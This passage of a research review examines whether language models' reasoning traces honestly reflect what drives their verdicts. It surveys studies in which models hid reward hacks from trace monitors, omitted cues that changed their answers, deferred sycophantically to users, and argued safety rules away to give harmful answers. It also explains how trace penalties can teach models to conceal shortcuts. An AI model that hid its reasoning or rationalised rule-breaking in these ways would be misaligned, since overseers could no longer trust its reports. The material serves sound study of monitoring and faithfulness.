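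One of their cases shows how a stated reason can omit what changed the verdict. A man had questioned his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea because caffeine makes her severely anxious. The researchers replaced his closing question about whether he was at fault with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." Three of four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him. Claude 3.7 now wrote that he was "overstepping boundaries", though his behaviour was the same in both versions. His confidence may be a fair reason to judge him more harshly, but if so, the explanation should have included it.

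Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, saw a similar pattern on a larger scale. They put short, unrelated passages, for example about a picnic or a foul smell, before moral questions. In Reddit disputes, these passages shifted the probabilities of particular verdicts by up to 28 points on average, but the moral values in the models' explanations didn't vary significantly. The classifier for those values recognised only five broad kinds, so it could have missed subtler changes. The traces also sometimes reveal the influence, as when Qwen3-4B wrote that an unpleasant experience with a roommate, described in the unrelated passage, might affect the user's decision.

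Here is how a fuller test might work. A woman has learned that her brother's business partner is planning to leave the firm, and she has promised to keep it secret. She asks a model whether to tell her brother. The experimenter runs each version 50 times, with these invented results:

| Version | Advises silence | Main reason in the traces |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 45 | Her promise |
| Original, run again | 43 | Her promise |
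| The firm sells tiles instead of lamps | 44 | Her promise |
| She made no promise | 42 | The partner's privacy |
| Her friends think she should tell him | 20 | For telling: her brother's money is at risk |

The two runs of the original differ by 2, so the change from lamps to tiles had no visible effect, as it should.

When the promise was removed, the model gave a different reason but its advice hardly changed. Privacy may be a sufficient reason on its own, or the model may tend to advise silence anyway and cite whatever reason supports it. The experimenter could test this by removing both reasons, using a version in which the woman made no promise and the partner has already told the staff. If the model still advises silence, neither reason had much influence on its advice.

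The last row is the clearest evidence of an unfaithful rationale. The friends' opinion changed the advice in about half the runs, yet the traces cite a financial risk that was just as great in the original. A faithful trace would mention the friends' opinion if it changed the advice, so the experimenter doesn't have to decide whether that opinion is morally relevant or whether the woman should tell her brother.

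Testing a model on the same versions of a prompt before and after training on value rationales would show whether the training made its stated reasons a better guide to its verdicts. This would not establish that the model used those reasons, because changing the prompt could alter the trace and the verdict separately, as in Bao and colleagues' common-cause structure.

To test whether the model uses a stated reason, the experimenter has to keep the prompt fixed and vary the trace. The experimenter can stop the original trace just before the model weighs the promise described in the prompt, then let the model continue many times. In some continuations the model will treat the promise as decisive, and in others as minor. If the advice differs between the two groups, what the model wrote from that point on affected its verdict. The new traces shouldn't deny that the promise was made, because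 the model could notice the mistake. Using the model's own continuations also avoids the problem that Macar and colleagues had with inserted sentences.

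## What happens to stated reasons under training pressure

Tests that change the facts of a dilemma or the text of a trace show how a finished model's reasons relate to its decisions, but further training can change that relation, even unintentionally. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. The model mentioned shortcuts less but didn't take fewer.

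### What Google's percentages measure

The figures come from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) quotes the passage, which gives three changes during training.

| Measure | Change | Measured against |
|---|---|---|
| Terms related to reward hacking | Down 61% | Their frequency at the start |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% | Their frequency at the start |
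| Silent hacks, which the model did not put into words | From 11.2% to 36.4% | All hacks at that point in training |

The share of silent hacks could have risen without any increase in their number. Suppose there were 1,000 hacks at the start, 112 of them silent. If the number of silent hacks stayed the same and the number of open ones fell from 888 to about 196, the silent share would rise from 11.2% to 36.4%, and the penalty would have removed most of the hacking.

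The 26% rise in features associated with hacks suggests that this isn't what happened. If hacks rose by the same proportion, the 100 would have become 126, about 46 of them silent and 80 open. Silent hacks would then be four times as common as before, while open ones would have fallen by only a tenth. Hacking terms fell much more, by 61%, so the remaining open traces may have used fewer of them, or traces without hacks may have dropped them too.

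Google also looked at a comparable run with the model's thoughts hidden. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty changed the wording. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused more hacking, since models often find more shortcuts as training goes on. The run was small and not part of any production model.

Training can teach a model to leave shortcuts out of its stated reasons even if the model never planned to hide anything. Suppose the model gets 1 point when its program passes the tests and loses 0.5 points if it mentions taking a shortcut. An honest attempt that succeeds 40% of the time gets 0.4 points on average, while a shortcut that passes the tests gets 0.5 if the model mentions it and 1 if it doesn't. Training therefore favours unmentioned shortcuts as soon as the model happens to produce some.

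### Imitation, answer rewards and trace rewards

Fine-tuning on approved value rationales doesn't apply quite the same pressure, because supervised fine-tuning never scores the model's own bad thoughts. But it makes approved traces more likely and so makes others less likely, including candid ones such as "The tenant will be pleased if I sign this." The model could learn to write about the manager's consent every time, even when it goes on to sign.

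Filtering the examples can add a bias closer to the one in Google's run. Suppose 11.2% of a teacher's bad examples have innocent-looking traces. A filter that checks traces might remove 95% of the openly bad examples but only half of the innocent-looking ones. About 56% of the bad examples the student trains on would then have innocent-looking traces. A developer can reduce this risk by also checking the answers without the traces.

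Rewards on the answer alone, like those that *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* describes for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, don't favour an accurate trace over a misleading one. They may still put some indirect pressure on the trace. One of several concerns about traces listed in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) is that the same model writes both the trace and the graded answer. If rewards teach the model not to mention shortcuts in its answers, it might omit them from its traces too.

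Scoring the trace puts the most direct pressure on stated reasons. Rewarding good reasons, as An and Du's keyword reward does, has the same weakness as penalizing bad ones, because the model can write better reasons without changing its decision.

### Arguing that the rule doesn't apply

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, studied what happens when rewards for a model's answers conflict with rules it has already learned. They trained gpt-oss-20b on documents about a constitution, then on traces and answers that applied it, and then with rewards for answers that followed it. Finally, they rewarded the model for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. They never scored the traces during reinforcement learning.

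The original gpt-oss-20b, without the constitutional training, went from 8% harmful answers on such requests to 82% in 60 steps. The constitution-trained models reached 60% in that time and were about level with the original after 120 steps. A model trained on a constitution without the rule against harm learned about as slowly as the others, so that rule doesn't explain the delay.

The traces differed much more than the answers. When the constitution-trained models gave a harmful answer, they first argued that their rules did not apply in 92% of cases, compared with 34% for the original model after the same rewards. In one trace, a model dismissed a shiv as "just a small weapon", and in another, a model excused the use of stolen credit cards as a "non-lethal crime".

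A likely explanation is that the models had learned by imitation to consult their rules, and the rewards then changed their answers without removing that habit. A model can keep the habit and still earn the reward by citing a rule and then finding an exception to it. The value rationale remains in the trace but no longer prevents the conduct it was meant to prevent. Starting the trace with a reminder of the constitution did not bring the rate of harmful answers close to its original level.

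The experiment also tested whether giving reasons for a norm protects it. Khursheed and colleagues used three constitutions with the same five rules. One gave no reasons, one told the model to follow the rules because the constitution assigned them, and one derived the other rules from a commitment to American interests. Models trained on the last two cited the motivation their constitution gave when asked about their choices on the preference rules. But after the final stage, all three kinds of model were about equally harmful and argued their rules away about equally often.

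This is evidence that not every reason makes a rule more robust. It is less informative about moral reasons, because the reason given for avoiding harm was that America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. A reason that mentioned the people who would be hurt might have worked better. Each constitution also had only one training run.

Howe and Carroll (2025) found similar arguments in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* when they reversed the order. They first rewarded Llama 3 8B for behaviours such as complying with harmful requests, then put a constitution that forbade the behaviour in the prompt. In one trace, the model wrote that writing a racist essay would be good for society because it would make people angry and so raise awareness.

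This has been called motivated reasoning, or arguing towards a conclusion one already wants. It differs from unfaithful reasoning because a trace could accurately record a biased process, though such a trace can still mislead a reader. As training went on, a small monitoring model that read the reasoning increasingly approved violations it had caught when it saw only the answer. The reasoning misled a larger monitor in at most 2 of about 60 cases.

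Howe and Carroll's main prompt may have encouraged some of this, because on every task except harmful requests they asked the model for the response it thought correct before taking it through the constitution. Without that instruction, the trend usually still appeared but was less smooth.

### How often models leave out a cue

The standard test for unmentioned influences adds a cue to a question. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), for example, the cue is a claim that a Stanford professor favours an answer the model did not choose before. If the model switches to that answer, the experimenter checks whether the trace mentions the professor.

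Traces often leave such cues out. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, had a monitoring model read traces from gpt-oss-120b on questions about logical entailment. The monitor detected the cue's influence in only 12% of the cases where the cue had changed the answer. Results vary between models and tasks. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though the comparison used only cues that invited the model to agree with the user. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases where models denied seeing a hint that had affected their answers.

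Explanations to the user can omit influences that appear in the trace. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), the researchers inserted reasons into models' traces, such as avoiding Einstein "because I hate humans". The insertions changed the outputs, but when the researchers asked about the changes, the models failed to acknowledge the inserted reasoning in over 90% of cases with extreme reasons like this one. A developer who trains on user-facing explanations therefore can't assume that they will match the trace.

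These rates measure unfaithfulness only approximately. A cue may lead a model to a sound argument that it then reports accurately, and a trace may mention a cue that had no effect. Some switches happen by chance. In Hase and Potts's experiments, gpt-oss-120b changed 16% of its answers to general-knowledge questions when test cues were added, while two samples without a cue disagreed 4% of the time, so up to a quarter of the apparent influence could be noise, which even a perfectly faithful trace would not mention.

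### Cutting the trace short

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, developed a test, called TRACE, that doesn't depend on what the model admits. It relies on the idea that a shortcut usually takes less work than the real problem. They cut a trace at several points, force the model to answer immediately, and record the average reward at each point. The score is the area under the resulting curve:

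TRACE = ∫₀¹ E[reward if the model answers after a share t of its trace] dt

Suppose researchers cut a trace after 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of its length. A model that solves the problem honestly might earn rewards of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1, for an overall score of 0.35. A model that copies a leaked answer might earn 0.8, 0.9, 1, 1 and 1, for an overall score of 0.95. The test flags a response if its overall score is above the model's average before reinforcement learning.

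In one experiment, the prompt included the correct answer to a mathematics problem, disguised as the problem's ID number. A 3-billion-parameter model learned to copy it while writing plausible working. To identify the real hacks, the researchers replaced the answer with a wrong number and checked whether the model then failed. TRACE detected these hacks with an F1 score, which balances missed hacks against false alarms, of nearly 1, while a monitor that read the reasoning traces levelled off near 0.7. On programming problems, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor scored below 0.1.

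The test would need changes to work on value rationales. A dilemma has no agreed reward, so the experimenter would have to measure how early the model's eventual advice becomes available. An early answer would also be weaker evidence in a dilemma. Wang and colleagues warn that a model's trace tends to be post-hoc when the model can answer in one step or guess from a few options, and many moral test questions offer only two. A model that immediately declines to provide the tenant's signature may still be doing so because consent is missing.

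### Training models to admit influences

Hase and Potts tried to make traces more faithful by training them to reveal how the model would behave in other circumstances. Their method has four steps:

1. The model answers a question with a cue and again without it.
2. Another model, the simulator, reads the trace and answer from the version with the cue and predicts the answer to the version without it.
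3. If the prediction is wrong, the original model rewrites its trace to state the cue's influence, until the simulator predicts correctly or ten attempts have failed.
4. Training makes the successful traces more likely and the misleading ones less likely.

The method doesn't teach the model to ignore cues. In one moral example, a woman eats a doughnut her husband was saving, and the prompt adds that the user doesn't think this was unacceptable. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed and called the matter minor. After training, it gave the same answer but wrote that it would normally judge the act unacceptable and would "align with your perspective". The response was just as sycophantic as before, but a reader could now tell that the model was deferring to the user.

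On the entailment questions, the share of cue influence that the monitor detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Hase and Potts also trained and tested on two parts of the ETHICS benchmark, covering everyday morality and justice. Their main measure is the G-mean, which is high only when the monitor both detects influence and avoids false alarms:

G-mean = √(share of real influence detected × (1 − false alarm rate))

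It rose by 31 to 48 points (out of 100) on the two ETHICS sets, the entailment questions and a set of legal questions.

The gains extended to cues that the model had not seen in training. On general-knowledge questions with such cues, the G-mean reached 81% with rewritten traces, while reinforcement learning without rewriting levelled off at about 67%. The gains also extended to moral questions when the training contained none: after gpt-oss-20b trained on general-knowledge questions, its G-mean on everyday morality rose from 36% to 64%. If the false alarm rate was 3% both times, the monitor would have detected about 13% of the influence before training and about 42% after, so it would still have missed more than half.

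The G-mean improved much less on cues that argued against an answer. For Qwen3-235B, it rose from 34% to 72% on cues that favoured an answer, but only from 53% to 57% on cues that marked an answer as incorrect. This matters for moral decisions because some of the most worrying influences may count against a person or an option. If a foreign-sounding name made a model less likely to help the tenant, the model's stated reasons might still not mention the name.

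Hase and Potts also tried more general changes to the questions, which are closer to changing one fact in a dilemma. The simulator's accuracy improved by only about 2 points on the entailment questions. On everyday morality, it improved because the model's answers became more predictable, not because the traces became more informative. Training on cues did not transfer to these general changes either. So the method taught models to report a recognisable kind of outside influence far better than it taught them to explain their ordinary moral judgements.

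Rewarding useful traces too strongly can also make the model follow cues more often, because a trace is most useful to the simulator when a cue has changed the answer. Hase and Potts chose a reward that kept the rate of cue-following roughly constant in their larger models.

### Rewarding traces that predict the answer

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, avoid naming any particular influence. They reward a trace for containing information about the answer that follows. For a prompt x, the model writes n traces r₁ to rₙ, each with an answer. The reward for trace rᵢ and answer aᵢ is

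(1/|aᵢ|) × [ log p(aᵢ | x, rᵢ) − log( (1/n) Σ p(aᵢ | x, r_k) ) ]

where |aᵢ| is the length of the answer in tokens and the sum runs over all n traces. Suppose there are two traces, and a refusal has a probability of 0.9 after its own trace and 0.1 after the other. The average is 0.5, so the part in square brackets is log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If the refusal is equally likely after both traces, the reward is 0.

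The method also limits how much the answers that follow a given trace can change, which makes it harder for the model to develop a private code. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) has a similar aim and trains models so that the information behind an answer passes through the trace.

To test whether their method could repair damage, Anwar and colleagues first trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to pass visible programming tests while evading a monitor. The monitor then caught 1.4% of its hacks. After the repair training, it caught 37.4%, while false alarms rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. Rewarding longer traces instead raised the detection rate only to 3.9%, so extra length doesn't explain the gain.

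The objective is limited for value rationales because a bare verdict such as "So decline the signature" can be enough to earn the reward. A model that always refuses would earn nothing for explaining why, because its answer is equally likely after every trace. Anwar and colleagues also note that training may lead the model to reveal the strategy it was already using, or to replace both its reasoning and its behaviour. Better monitoring results therefore don't prove that the new traces describe how the model made decisions before training.

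### Should developers supervise traces?

The best-known case for caution is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which calls readable traces a "fragile opportunity" for safety. Its authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. One of them, Dragan, also wrote a post with Popa that uses Google's accident to explain why the company doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The worry is that once a score depends on the trace, a trace that shows nothing wrong is no longer good evidence that nothing was wrong with the decision. Wang and colleagues expect the same problem with their own test, TRACE. They think that if developers penalised high TRACE scores, models would learn to hack in ways that appear only after the full trace, though they haven't tested this.

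Anwar and colleagues argue that developers should train for monitorability, as they already do for good behaviour. Leaving traces alone doesn't keep them informative, since training for shorter reasoning can remove information that a monitor needs. Khursheed and colleagues' results partly support this, because their models learned to argue rules away even though nobody scored the traces. But those arguments were visible, and penalising them might have led the models to break the rules without saying so.

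The two positions are closer than they seem. Anwar and colleagues use no feedback from a monitor, and they present their method as an addition to protecting traces from direct pressure. What the score rewards probably matters most. In Google's run, a hack scored better if the model did not mention it, while Hase and Potts's training gave a higher score for admitting a bad influence than for hiding it.

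Developers who reward approved value rationales could easily repeat Google's mistake. If a model signs the manager's name to please the tenant, a grader looking for good values will prefer a trace about the tenant's urgent need to one that admits the flattery. It seems safer to teach value rationales through examples, hide the trace from later graders, and check whether admissions become rarer on cues left out of training. The examples could also include traces in which the model notices a bad influence and corrects for it. Neither Hase and Potts nor Anwar and colleagues combined their methods with training on value rationales, so it is unknown whether a model can learn to give reasons that are both better and more honest.
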